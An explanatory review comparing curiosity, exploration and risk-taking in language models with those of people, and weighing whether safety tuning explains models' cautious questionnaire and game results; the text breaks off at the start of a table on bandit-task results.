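# Exploration and risk-taking in language models compared with humans, and the effect of safety tuning

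## Curiosity, risk and the stages of training a language model

Large language models, which most people know as assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, are computer programs that produce text. Researchers have given them personality questionnaires, hypothetical gambles and games that psychologists and economists use on people. In the games, a player has to find out which of several options pays best. In several such studies, the models' answers show more information-seeking and less thrill-seeking than people's answers do. The usual explanation is safety tuning, the part of training that developers add to make a model less harmful. On this view, training that rewards careful answers and refusals makes a model cautious in general.

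That explanation combines three claims: that models differ from people, that tuning causes the difference, and that the effect is systematic, meaning that it appears in models from different developers and on different kinds of task. Any of them could be true without the others. Models might differ from people only because of the text they learned from, or tuning might change every model considerably but in a direction that varies by developer. Each claim also needs different evidence. To compare models with people, a researcher must ask both the same questions under similar conditions. To show that tuning is the cause, the researcher must test the same model before and after tuning. To show that the effect is systematic, the researcher must test many models on several tasks, since a low score on one questionnaire may come from its wording.

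### What the curiosity questionnaire measures

Psychologists use the word curiosity broadly. *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* applies it to any wish to learn about or try out new information and surroundings. The paper distinguishes state curiosity, a passing experience, from trait curiosity, a person's stable tendency to seek knowledge. Researchers usually measure the trait by asking people to describe themselves.

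That definition is wide enough to cover both reading an encyclopaedia and bungee jumping. The most relevant questionnaire here, the Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale Revised (5DCR), scores these kinds of curiosity separately. The psychologist Todd Kashdan and colleagues published it in 2020. *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)* (Grüning and Lechner, 2022) documents the English version and reports how 483 adults in the United Kingdom answered it. The questionnaire has 24 statements, four for each of six subscales. Its name still counts five dimensions because Kashdan's team split an older subscale on social curiosity in two. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "completely", and the score on a subscale is the average of its four ratings. All four stress-tolerance statements describe trouble with uncertainty, so the scorer reverses their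 ratings.

| Subscale | What a high score means | Average among UK adults |
|---|---|---|
| Joyous exploration | Pleasure in learning new and unfamiliar things | 4.8 |
| Deprivation sensitivity | An urge to close a gap in knowledge, even when it is frustrating | 4.4 |
| Stress tolerance | Ability to cope with the unease that new situations bring | 4.3 |
| Social curiosity, general | Interest in how other people think and behave | 4.7 |
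| Social curiosity, covert | Interest in other people's private lives and conversations | 4.2 |
| Thrill seeking | Willingness to take risks for the sake of excitement | 3.7 |

From here on, information seeking means choosing to learn something because it fills a gap in knowledge, whether or not it brings a reward. Joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity are closest to this meaning. One deprivation-sensitivity item describes a person who works on a single problem for hours and cannot rest until they find the answer. Thrill seeking means willingness to accept risk or stress for a new or intense experience. One thrill-seeking item mentions wanting to fill spare time with slightly frightening activities, and another mentions friends. A language model has neither spare time nor friends, so it is unclear what a low rating from a model measures.

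In the British figures, people score about a point higher on joyous exploration than on thrill seeking, so a model that also scores higher on joyous exploration would differ from them only if its gap were wider. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Grüning and Lechner report average thrill seeking of 4.48 among respondents aged 18 to 30 and 3.03 among those over 50, so a model that scored 3.7 would fall below the young adults' average and above the older group's.

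Self-presentation may also play a part. Grüning and Lechner correlated each subscale with a measure of social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in ways that others approve of. People who scored high on it reported less thrill seeking (a correlation of −0.25) and somewhat more joyous exploration (0.18). These correlations are modest, but they run in the same direction as the profile that researchers report for models. A model whose training favoured answers that people approve of could report that profile without behaving any more cautiously.

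### Thrill seeking, exploration and risk aversion

Three tendencies that everyday speech runs together as "taking risks" need separate definitions, because a model could show any of them without the others.

Thrill seeking is the pursuit of exciting experiences in which the risk is part of the appeal, or at least worth accepting for the excitement. Exploration means trying an option whose outcome is poorly known instead of the one that looks best so far. A diner who tries an unknown restaurant instead of a reliable favourite is exploring, even if nothing about the evening is exciting, and what the diner learns may improve every later choice. (The subscale called joyous exploration measures something else, the enjoyment of learning.) Researchers distinguish between directed exploration, in which the player chooses the option they know least about, and random exploration, in which noise in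 the player's choices sometimes leads them away from the best-looking option, with no particular target.

The division matters for language models because their output normally involves chance. A model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software draws from them, so repeated runs differ. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper on software agents built from language models, argues that current agents explore only in this way, and that researchers should keep the word "curiosity" for systems that hold a model of what they are investigating and improve it as they interact. This is a proposal about terms, and a researcher could reasonably use the word more loosely, but there is a real risk of mistaking chance for curiosity when an agent tries many options.

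People can also seek information that has no use in later choices. *Real or bogus*, a study that used economic experiments to predict who falls for phishing, asked participants whether they would pay to learn the number of the lottery that had determined their payoff. Knowing the number could not change what they earned, but 55% were willing to pay something for it.

Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with the same or a higher expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. It applies even when the odds are fully known and there is nothing left to learn. Economists describe it with a utility function, u(x), which represents how much an agent values receiving an amount x. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If the function is concave, its curve flattens as x grows, so each further dollar adds less utility than the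 one before. A possible loss then matters more to the agent than a possible gain of the same size, and the agent will give up some expected money for certainty.

The standard form is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1

A single parameter, γ (gamma), sets how risk-averse the agent is. At γ = 0 the agent chooses by expected value alone, above 0 it is risk-averse, and below 0 it is risk-seeking.

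A gamble that pays $100 or $25 with equal probability has an expected value of $62.50. For an agent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), its expected utility is ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 25 = ln √(100 × 25) = ln 50. A certain $50 has the same utility, so the agent will accept it in place of the gamble, even though the gamble pays $12.50 more on average. Economists call the $50 the certainty equivalent. It falls to $40 when γ = 2 and rises to about $73 when γ = −1, a risk-seeking value.

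"Constant relative" means that the discount stays the same percentage when the stakes change. If both prizes are ten times larger, the logarithmic agent accepts $500 in place of an expected $625, again a reduction of 20%. Researchers can use a series of such choices to estimate the γ that best fits a person or a model. This γ summarises the choices but does not show why they were made. A model that always took the certain sum would receive a high γ whether it had learned a rule against gambling or had weighed the amounts.

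So a model could rate itself low on every thrill-seeking item, try each unknown option in a game, and value gambles at exactly their expected value. Only measurement can show whether these tendencies occur together in practice, and the most complete measurements are of people.

### How these traits go together in people

*Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure* (Jach, Cools and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2024) is the largest comparison of curiosity questionnaires with behaviour. Its 820 participants completed 15 personality measures and nine cognitive tasks testing information demand, meaning what information people look for and when. A single dimension, from directed to random exploration, captured what the tasks had in common, and personality measures predicted where a person fell on it.

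Thrill seeking, stress tolerance, extraversion, need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) and behavioural inhibition (sensitivity to possible punishment) were better predictors than joyous exploration, deprivation sensitivity and openness to experience. This was surprising because psychologists treat the latter three traits as the core of curiosity. Jach and colleagues conclude that personality questionnaires and cognitive tasks share only some of the processes called curiosity, and they advise caution in comparing results from the two.

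Better prediction does not necessarily mean that thrill seekers are better at finding things out. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* describes a task in which participants chose which part of a situation to look at before learning its total payoff. They tended to pick parts that were valuable in themselves but revealed little about the total, and this cost them money. People high in stress tolerance or need for cognition were more sensitive to how informative a query was. People high in thrill seeking were less sensitive, even though the thrill-seeking and stress-tolerance subscales might both seem to measure boldness.

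In *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans*, participants who were more curious about a room before entering it explored it more widely, and this link was stronger in people with high stress tolerance.

*Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity* (Wong, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at thrills, using the older and closely related trait of sensation seeking. The 527 participants first learned how many points each of six objects was worth. They then chose between the same objects again, but now each object could also trigger a short spinning animation, with a probability of 15, 50 or 85%. The animation did not affect the points. This design separates a liking for stimulation from a tolerance of not knowing whether it will come, because the animation is likely but fairly predictable at 85% and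 least predictable at 50%.

High sensation seekers spread their choices more widely and earned less. Their choices were more random (a correlation of 0.14), but the trait had no reliable overall relation to how much weight people gave to uncertainty. An unplanned analysis found that sensation seekers tolerated uncertainty more among people whose choices gave little weight to the animation, but less among those who gave it much weight. The effects are small, and Wong and colleagues point out that their measure of randomness also includes lapses and imperfect learning. Still, the wider sampling could not have been a useful search for information, because the animation revealed nothing about the rewards, though it might have looked like exploration to an observer who saw only the spread of choices.

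Even in people, it is doubtful that any one task measures exploration in general. In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) gave 678 participants five behavioural tasks and four self-report scales. Most of the behavioural measures agreed too little with one another, or with the self-reports, to count as measures of the same thing, and the best-fitting statistical model treated behaviour as specific to each task. But people were consistent within a task. When 254 of them returned a month later, their rate of switching between options in one game correlated at 0.51 with their earlier rate. The weak agreement between measures is hard to reconcile with the shared dimension that Jach and colleagues found. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Jach's team studied the demand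 for information and Anvari's studied the trade-off between trying new options and sticking with good ones.

Scores on different questionnaires correlate much more strongly. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity*, a study of curiosity scales in China, found high correlations among scales for curiosity about sensations, about knowledge and about other people. A model that answers several questionnaires consistently has therefore passed a fairly easy test. Its behaviour in games still has to be measured separately, one game at a time.

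### From base model to assistant

If a model does differ from people, the difference could have arisen at any of several stages of its training. The thrill-seeking item about frightening activities can illustrate what each stage might change.

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. Given the questionnaire item, the base model continues the document plausibly. It might produce a rating that a human respondent would give, or write the next item. It has learned to imitate many authors, both bold and timid, and has no consistent manner of its own.

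Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers, after which the model treats the item as a question and replies with a number. The examples also teach the model to respond in a certain manner, usually as a polite and even-tempered helper. This may lead it to give frightening activities a low rating even if no example mentions danger.

In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict the judgements and then uses its scores as a reward. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns directly from the pairs of answers. The judges may prefer an answer because it is accurate, clear, modest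 or harmless. If they favour modest answers, the rating for frightening activities may drop again.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that its developers judge harmful, such as requests for help making a weapon. The questionnaire item doesn't call for a refusal, so this stage would lower the rating only if its effects extended from dangerous requests to danger as a topic, or to the model's manner in general. Safety tuning here means refusal training plus the part of preference tuning that aims to reduce harm. Developers often mix or repeat these stages, and many now add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer.

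A researcher who tests only the finished assistant sees the combined effect of all the training stages and cannot tell which one produced a given result. If the assistant rates itself 2 out of 7 on thrill seeking, the base model may already have leaned that way, the example answers may have been mild in tone, the judges may have preferred modest answers, or refusal training may have changed behavior it was not meant to change. Comparing a heavily safety-tuned assistant with a lightly tuned one from another company helps little, because the two also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in every other training stage.

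A better design puts the same questions to copies of one model saved after each training stage. Even then, a change in score between the base model and the instruction-tuned model is hard to interpret. Base models often fail to answer questionnaires at all, so the change may show only that the model has learned to follow the format. Preference-tuning data usually mix judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harm, so a drop in thrill seeking after that stage could be attributed only to the stage as a whole. To attribute the drop to safety tuning, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same model that differ only in the harm-related data.

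## Curiosity questionnaires and the games that check them

*Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that language models favour information over thrills. Wang, Jiang and colleagues gave nine models the 5DCR, then used three games to check whether the models' choices matched their answers. They group the six subscales into three dimensions and test each with one game: information seeking (joyous exploration and deprivation sensitivity), thrill seeking (thrill seeking and stress tolerance) and social curiosity (both social subscales).

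### What nine models reported about themselves

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven that anyone can download: DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3, Gemma 3, InternLM3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. All were released in 2025 or earlier. In the table, 8B means that a model has eight billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

Each prompt introduced an item as a statement people often use to describe themselves, added that there were no right or wrong answers, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues ran the questionnaire 100 times on each model. They took the human scores from published psychological research. Those respondents were 36 years old on average, and about 90% worked full time and the rest part time.

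| | Joyous exploration | Deprivation sensitivity | Stress tolerance | Thrill seeking | Social, general | Social, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.58 | 6.20 | 4.40 | 4.71 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.08 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 4.88 | 2.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.92 | 4.38 | 6.01 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.60 | 5.45 | 3.75 | 4.18 | 5.28 | 3.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.75 | 6.23 | 3.98 | 4.58 | 6.25 | 5.00 |
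| InternLM3 8B | 5.58 | 5.58 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 5.80 | 4.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.25 | 5.60 | 4.18 | 4.40 | 5.50 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.03 | 4.93 | 3.88 | 4.32 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.65 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.06 | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| People | 5.03 | 4.54 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 4.86 | 4.16 |

Eight of the nine models score above people on joyous exploration, and the ninth ties with them. All nine score higher than people on deprivation sensitivity and lower on thrill seeking. The gap in thrill seeking varies widely, with GPT-4o 0.22 points below the human average and Gemini 3.35 points below. Every model except Gemini falls further below people on stress tolerance than on thrill seeking.

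Some of these averages have hardly any actual answers near them. DeepSeek's ratings for stress tolerance have a standard deviation of 2.98, almost the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 7, so most of the ratings must be at or near the two ends. Gemini's ratings on the same subscale are nearly as divided.

The human group that Wang and colleagues used averages 4.93 on thrill seeking, far above the 3.7 that Grüning and Lechner found among British adults. Compared with the British average, only Gemini would look averse to thrills, since the other eight models score above it. The difference between humans and models in how joyous exploration compares with thrill seeking holds up better. British adults score about 1.1 points higher on joyous exploration than on thrill seeking, and the gap is wider in every model except Qwen2.5 14B (0.7), reaching 1.4 points in Llama, 1.9 in GPT-4o and 4.5 in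 Gemini. In Wang and colleagues' human group, the gap is only 0.1.

To put the differences on a common scale, the paper uses Cohen's d:

d = (model average − human average) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the two groups. A d of −0.5 means that the model's average is half a standard deviation below the human average. Wang and colleagues write that the values for thrill seeking are consistently negative, but their figure shows positive values for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The positive values must be wrong, because both models' averages are below the human average, which makes d negative.

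| | Thrill seeking, average ± standard deviation | d in the published figure | d from the averages and deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.71 ± 0.49 | +0.44 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.58 ± 1.59 | −2.30 | −2.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.38 ± 1.49 | +0.30 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.18 ± 1.07 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.58 ± 0.86 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| InternLM3 8B | 4.13 ± 0.81 | not shown | −0.68 |
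| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.40 ± 0.66 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.32 ± 0.88 | −0.41 | −0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.06 ± 0.18 | −0.64 | −0.84 |
| People | 4.93 ± 1.46 | | |

The last column gives the two groups equal weight. Weighting them by size, at about 500 people and 100 runs, reproduces the six negative values in the figure to within 0.05. GPT-4o and DeepSeek still come out negative, at about −0.16 and −0.38, where the figure has positive values. The sizes do not match either, so a lost minus sign would not explain the error. The figure also gives DeepSeek a d of 3.36 for deprivation sensitivity, but the averages and standard deviations imply about 1. With the signs corrected, every model falls below this human group on thrill seeking, as the paper's text states, but the difference is small for GPT-4o and Gemma.

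### Consistency, personas and a look inside one model

An average means little if the four items of a subscale do not belong together. Wang and colleagues measure this with McDonald's omega, the share of the variation in the answers that the items have in common:

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

For each item, λ is the strength of its link to the common factor and θ is the variation the factor doesn't explain. Researchers usually want an omega of at least 0.8. Human answers reach that on all six subscales, with 0.88 for thrill seeking. Of the six models compared, only Llama reaches it on thrill seeking (0.81), while GPT-4o has 0.71 and Gemini 0.51. Gemini's omega on joyous exploration is 0.29.

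Wang and colleagues take the low omega values as a sign that the models match patterns in human data and have no stable motive. But a model with a perfectly steady preference and a little noise in each answer would also get a low omega. People's ratings of the four thrill-seeking items rise and fall together because some people like thrills more than others do. Repeated runs of one model have no such differences, only randomness in text generation and any variation in the prompt. The paper also reports a perfect omega of 1.000 for DeepSeek, which rated every joyous-exploration item 7 in every run, although the coefficient has no meaning when nothing varies.

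The other two tests used only Qwen2.5 7B. In the first, Wang and colleagues gave the model a persona before the questionnaire, such as a curious student or a human with no emotions. The scores shifted substantially on all six subscales, which shows how easily a prompt can change the profile. This does not rule out a default disposition, because people can also answer a questionnaire in character when asked.

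The second test used a technique called the logit lens to look inside the model. A language model computes its output through a stack of layers, and the logit lens reads each intermediate layer as if it were the last, which shows what the model would have answered at that point. The curiosity scores stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only in the last four. Wang and colleagues conclude that curiosity takes shape late and does not drive the whole computation. But any rating has to become readable at some layer, and the paper has no comparison with a question unrelated to curiosity, so the late rise may only reflect how this model produces a number.

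### Letters, windows and a stranger

The games should help check the questionnaires, since a model's choices in a game do not depend on how it describes itself. The published article shows the game results as charts. The first version, *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), also gives numbers for some of the results.

The game for information seeking comes from a 2021 study by the psychologists Singh and Manjaly. The model gets a nine-letter English word with two or four letters missing and completes it to earn a bonus. It then chooses whether to see the correct answer by picking one of four replies, which range from an urgent need to know to no need at all. The researchers presented each of the 60 words ten times. Models chose to see the answer in 70 to 80% of cases, compared with 37.8% for people.

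Looking at the answer is weaker evidence of information seeking than it first appears. The main text of the article describes the choice as free, which would make curiosity the most likely reason to look, but the prompt in the appendix warns the model that it will lose part of its bonus. Accepting that penalty is not a stronger sign of curiosity in a model, because a person with a smaller bonus loses money and a model loses nothing. Looking may also reflect doubt. Language models handle text in chunks that usually span several letters, which makes spelling puzzles awkward for them, and a player who doubts a guess has more reason to check it. To separate curiosity from doubt, a researcher would have to compare models and people who were equally sure of their answers.

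To measure thrill seeking, Wang and colleagues adapted a game that Jirout and Klahr designed in 2012 to study scientific curiosity in children. The player sits in a submarine and chooses between two windows. One window may hide a fish of a known kind, and the other a fish from a list of two to six kinds, or one the player knows nothing about. Earlier choices determine which pair comes next, and the score is the total uncertainty that the player accepted. Every model scored lower than people did. Llama came closest, with a gap of 15%, while InternLM hardly ever chose the uncertain window.

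Wang and colleagues read the models' tendency to choose the known fish as a lack of thrill seeking, but seeing an unfamiliar fish is not much of a thrill, and the two windows offer equal rewards with no chance of a loss. The tendency is therefore a distaste for the unpredictable, or perhaps a lack of interest in it, rather than risk aversion, which requires a gamble over outcomes that the player values differently. Jirout and Klahr built the game around gaps in knowledge, and a player who opens the uncertain window closes such a gap. On that reading, the game measures information seeking, and its result contradicts that of the word game, in which the same models usually asked for the missing word. The contrast between curious and cautious behaviour thus depends partly on how the researchers labelled the second game.

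The wording may have pushed models towards the safe choice. In the article's illustration, the prompt places the model at the bottom of the sea and has it choose which window to open, and the sample reply gives safety as the reason for its choice. A child looking at a picture of a porthole knows that opening it reveals a fish, but a model that has only the text might reasonably associate opening a window there with drowning.

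In the game for social curiosity, the tested model chats for ten rounds with a stranger, played by another language model with a randomly assigned personality type. Wang and colleagues identify this other model as Grok-3 in one place and GPT-4 in another. The score is the number of questions the tested model asks about the stranger. Afterwards it guesses the stranger's type, and the researchers keep only the conversations in which it guessed correctly. This filter probably favours conversations with many questions, since asking helps a model to guess. GPT-4o and Gemini asked more questions than people did. Gemma, InternLM and Qwen asked about as many, and DeepSeek and Llama asked slightly fewer.

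Across the nine models, questionnaire scores are poor predictors of play in the games. Wang and colleagues argue that the two measures agree, because in both the models score higher on information than on thrills. The averages across models do show this pattern, but individual models rank differently on the questionnaire than in the games. DeepSeek rates its general social curiosity at 6.01, more than a point above people, yet it asked the stranger fewer questions than they did. Gemini rates itself level with people and asked more. Gemini also reports by far the least thrill seeking, but the most cautious player in the submarine game was InternLM, whose self-report is ordinary. Llama was the boldest player, yet it rates its thrill seeking below that of GPT-4o, Gemma and DeepSeek. If the questionnaire measured a disposition that also guided the models' choices, their scores should predict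 their play better than they do.

### From "stronger curiosity" to no trait at all

In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues concluded that models generally show stronger curiosity than people, and that the games had confirmed the questionnaire. The version published in July 2026 reports the same questionnaire scores, although the stated number of runs rose from 10 to 100. It concludes nearly the opposite, that the models' answers resemble human curiosity but do not reflect an intrinsic trait. Most of the new support comes from the persona and logit-lens tests on one small model. The later, more modest conclusion is better, but the mismatch between the models' questionnaire answers and their behavior in the games supports it more strongly than the logit-lens test does.

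The preprint describes the models' conservative choices but does not attribute them to safety training. The published article calls them "consistent with safety-biased training" and elsewhere offers a second explanation, that models fit human behavioural data. Wang and colleagues did not test any model before and after tuning, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The safety explanation would also need to account for the large differences among assistants, whose thrill-seeking scores range from 1.58 to 4.71.

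In a final experiment, the researchers told models to reason like a curious student who keeps asking "what if" and "why". On a test of detective-style reasoning, this raised the accuracy of the small model GPT-4o-mini to 45.2%, from 42.8% with an ordinary instruction to think step by step, but the model also wrote almost twice as much. Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, gave similar instructions to groups of models that work together. The groups did better on seven of eight tasks when some or all members had been told to be curious. Borah's team explicitly treats this curiosity as a feature of the prompt, not a human-like trait. If one sentence in a prompt can make a model behave more curiously, then a low score under a neutral prompt reflects the model's default behavior and is weak evidence of what it can do.

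### The questions that models ask in conversation

Ordinary conversations offer another way to measure information seeking, because nobody has told the model that its curiosity is being measured. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) searched four public collections of conversations for questions the assistant asked the user. They count a question as curiosity-oriented if it explores a gap in understanding, for example by asking about causes, assumptions or other points of view. Asking which format the user wants, or whether to continue, does not count. They sorted the questions with GPT-5 mini, and human annotators agreed with it in 92% of the cases they checked.

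The paper's headline figure is that 17 to 28% of all questions were curiosity-oriented. The underlying table takes its percentages from every candidate that the software extracted, including quiz items and lines of fictional dialogue that were not addressed to the user. As a share of genuine questions, the figures are higher:

| Collection | Who wrote the assistant's side | Genuine questions | Curiosity-oriented |
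|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | models | 50,989 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | models | 21,462 | 29% |
| OASST1 | people | 3,116 | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | models | 159,918 | 21% |

In OASST1, volunteers played the assistant, and the share of their questions that were curiosity-oriented falls within the models' range. The comparison is rough because the collections differ in their users and topics, but it suggests that the assistant role may explain the low shares as well as any trait of language models does. A helper with a task to finish mostly asks about the task. The share also depends on the topic. In WildChat, about 70% of the assistant's questions were curiosity-oriented when the user had just put forward an argument.

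The figures for individual models don't support the safety explanation. GPT-4 (54%) and Claude 2 (48%), both commercial assistants with extensive preference tuning, had higher shares than most of the freely available models, such as Llama 2 13B (23%). Borah and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a ranking, because the models had different users. All of the models are also now several generations old. The shares describe only the mix of questions a model asks, so a model that rarely asks any could still have a high share.

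In a follow-up survey, 50 people compared three replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question and a curiosity-oriented question. They mostly preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would keep them thinking about the topic. If the people who judge answers for preference tuning have the same taste, tuning could make models ask fewer questions even when it isn't aimed at safety.

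*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions written by six models. The models were told to imagine being from each country and to write ten questions on each of 16 topics. Their questions were more open-ended than people's, which is consistent with a strong tendency to seek information, but varied much less from country to country, with a standard deviation of 0.029 against 0.079 for people. The models also wrote their questions on instruction, while people presumably posted theirs because they wanted to know something.

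On the study's measures of style, Llama 3 8B was closest to people, at a distance of 0.25, and GPT-5 was furthest away, at 0.42. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea suggest that larger models go through heavier RLHF and safety tuning, which makes their output more generic. They did not test this directly, and the other models' distances fit the idea loosely at best. Llama 3 70B is almost nine times as large as Llama 3 8B but nearly as close to people (0.27), and GPT-4o (0.28) is slightly closer than the much smaller Qwen3 14B (0.29).

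In the same study, researchers told Llama 3 8B that it was a curious agent and gave it short statements that invited a follow-up, such as one about a guest who walks straight into someone's kitchen. None of its replies contained a question. After light additional training on questions from Reddit, 75% of its replies did. So a lack of questions may reflect little more than the kind of reply the model was trained on.

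### Self-reported risk-taking and the problem of bodily danger

Thrill seeking is one of the 5DCR's six subscales. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), which psychologists introduced in 2002, deals entirely with risk and distinguishes between kinds of risk. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models a version with 50 activities, ten in each of five domains. Each model rated how likely it would be to do each activity, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). The researchers converted the total to a percentage of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20, and a model that answers "not sure" to every item scores 60.

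| Domain | Lowest score | Median of 12 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 52 (Gemma 2 9B) | 68 | 74 (Moonshot v1) |
| Recreation | 52 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 72 | 82 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Finance | 36 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 50 | 80 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Health and safety | 20 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 31 | 52 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Ethics | 20 (five models) | 22 | 28 (Vicuna 7B) |

Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious model (38.4) and Llama 3.2 3B was the least cautious (61.2). Each model's score changed little when Zeng and colleagues repeated the test.

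The models are not cautious in every domain. Nine of the 12 score above the midpoint for recreation, which includes dangerous sports and is the domain closest to thrill seeking. The models reject nearly all risk only in ethics, where the items include cheating on taxes and shoplifting, and, in most cases, in health. Training against harmful behaviour could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary human morality in the training text, since most people would also say they are unlikely to shoplift. The scores allow comparisons between models, but showing that models differ from people would require human answers to the same 50 items.

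Zeng and colleagues also wrote a longer scale of 106 minor and serious ethical violations. Three GPT models scored close to its minimum, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer. Because a refusal produces no score, comparisons using such a scale can exclude the models that safety tuning affected most.

The health items show why answers to any questionnaire of this kind are hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself unlikely to smoke a pack of cigarettes a day, and Llama 3.2 3B rated itself likely to do so. Neither model can smoke, so Llama's answer makes sense only as that of an imagined person. Claude's could be a literal statement about a computer program, health advice in the form of a rating, or the answer of a more prudent imagined person. The rating would be the same in each case, but only the last two involve caution. In 2023, one research team dropped a sensation-seeking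 inventory from its tests of language models because it included items about physical danger.

This problem bears on the main finding from the 5DCR. The joyous exploration items concern learning and challenging problems, which can plausibly apply to a language model, while the thrill-seeking items require a body that can be hurt. A model that rated each statement only by whether it applied to a computer program would report high information seeking and low thrill seeking, even without any training in caution. Gemini's answers look most like this, with low ratings for thrills and for covert interest in other people's lives (2.90) but a high rating for the pleasure of learning. The high DOSPERT scores for recreation show that many models do not answer so literally, at least with the DOSPERT prompt.

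Researchers could test the literal reading by rewriting the items around risks that a model can take, such as proposing an unconventional solution that may fail. If the thrill-seeking score then rose to the human level, the original gap would have come from the items. If it stayed low, caution would become the more plausible explanation.

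## Exploration in bandit tasks and discovery games

Games for points avoid the problem of bodily danger, because a model can win or lose points just as a person can. The simplest is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. The player has a fixed number of rounds to earn as many points as possible from several machines, or arms, which give points at different rates that the player doesn't know. Trying an arm that looks worse usually earns fewer points, but that arm may be the best.

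### Regret and two ways to explore

Researchers score a player by regret, the reward that the player gave up by not choosing the best arm in every round:

R = Σ (μ* − μₐ)

The sum runs over all rounds, μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, and μₐ is the average payoff of the arm the player chose in that round. Regret does not show how a player explored. Someone who picks the best arm by luck in the first round and never switches has zero regret, despite knowing nothing about the other arms.

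Suppose option A has paid an average of 60 points over three draws, and option B paid 55 on its only draw. A player who looks only at the averages takes A. A player who explores in a directed way adds an uncertainty bonus to each average, which shrinks as the option becomes better known. If the bonus is 20 divided by the square root of the number of draws, the scores are:

A: 60 + 20/√3 ≈ 71.5

B: 55 + 20/√1 = 75

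This player chooses B. If B yields 55 again, B's score falls to about 69.1 and the player goes back to A. A standard algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) works the same way, but its bonus also grows slowly with the total number of rounds, so it eventually retries even options it hasn't chosen for a long time.

The other way to explore is to choose noisily. A common formula, the softmax, turns the difference between the averages into a probability:

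P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(60 − 55)))

With β = 0.1 the player takes B 38% of the time, and with β = 1 less than 1% of the time. This is random exploration, in which the number of draws has no effect. The player would try B just as often if its 55 were the average of a hundred draws.

To find out how much of each a player uses, psychologists fit a formula that contains both. The probability of choosing option k is proportional to

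exp(β[Q + φS + ρL])

Q is the player's estimate of the option's average payoff, and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. L is 1 if the player chose the option in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A positive φ (phi) means directed exploration, while a player wary of unfamiliar options would have a negative φ. A low β means noisy choice, and a positive ρ (rho) means a habit of repeating the last choice.

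### People and models with fixed and drifting payoffs

*Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted this formula to people and models in two games. The first has two arms whose average payoffs stay fixed for the ten rounds of a game. Its human data come from 45 people who had each played 20 such games online for an earlier study. The second game has four arms whose payoffs drift over 300 rounds, so a good player must keep rechecking arms that used to be worse. Its human data come from 31 men, mostly university students, who had played it on a placebo in a drug study.

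The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, along with o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which the paper treats as their reasoning counterparts. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Each prompt told the model that it was a real human player, listed all earlier choices and payoffs, and asked for the next choice. Each model played the first game 300 times and the second 15 times.

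| | β, fixed | φ, fixed | Regret, fixed | β, drifting | φ, drifting | Regret, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
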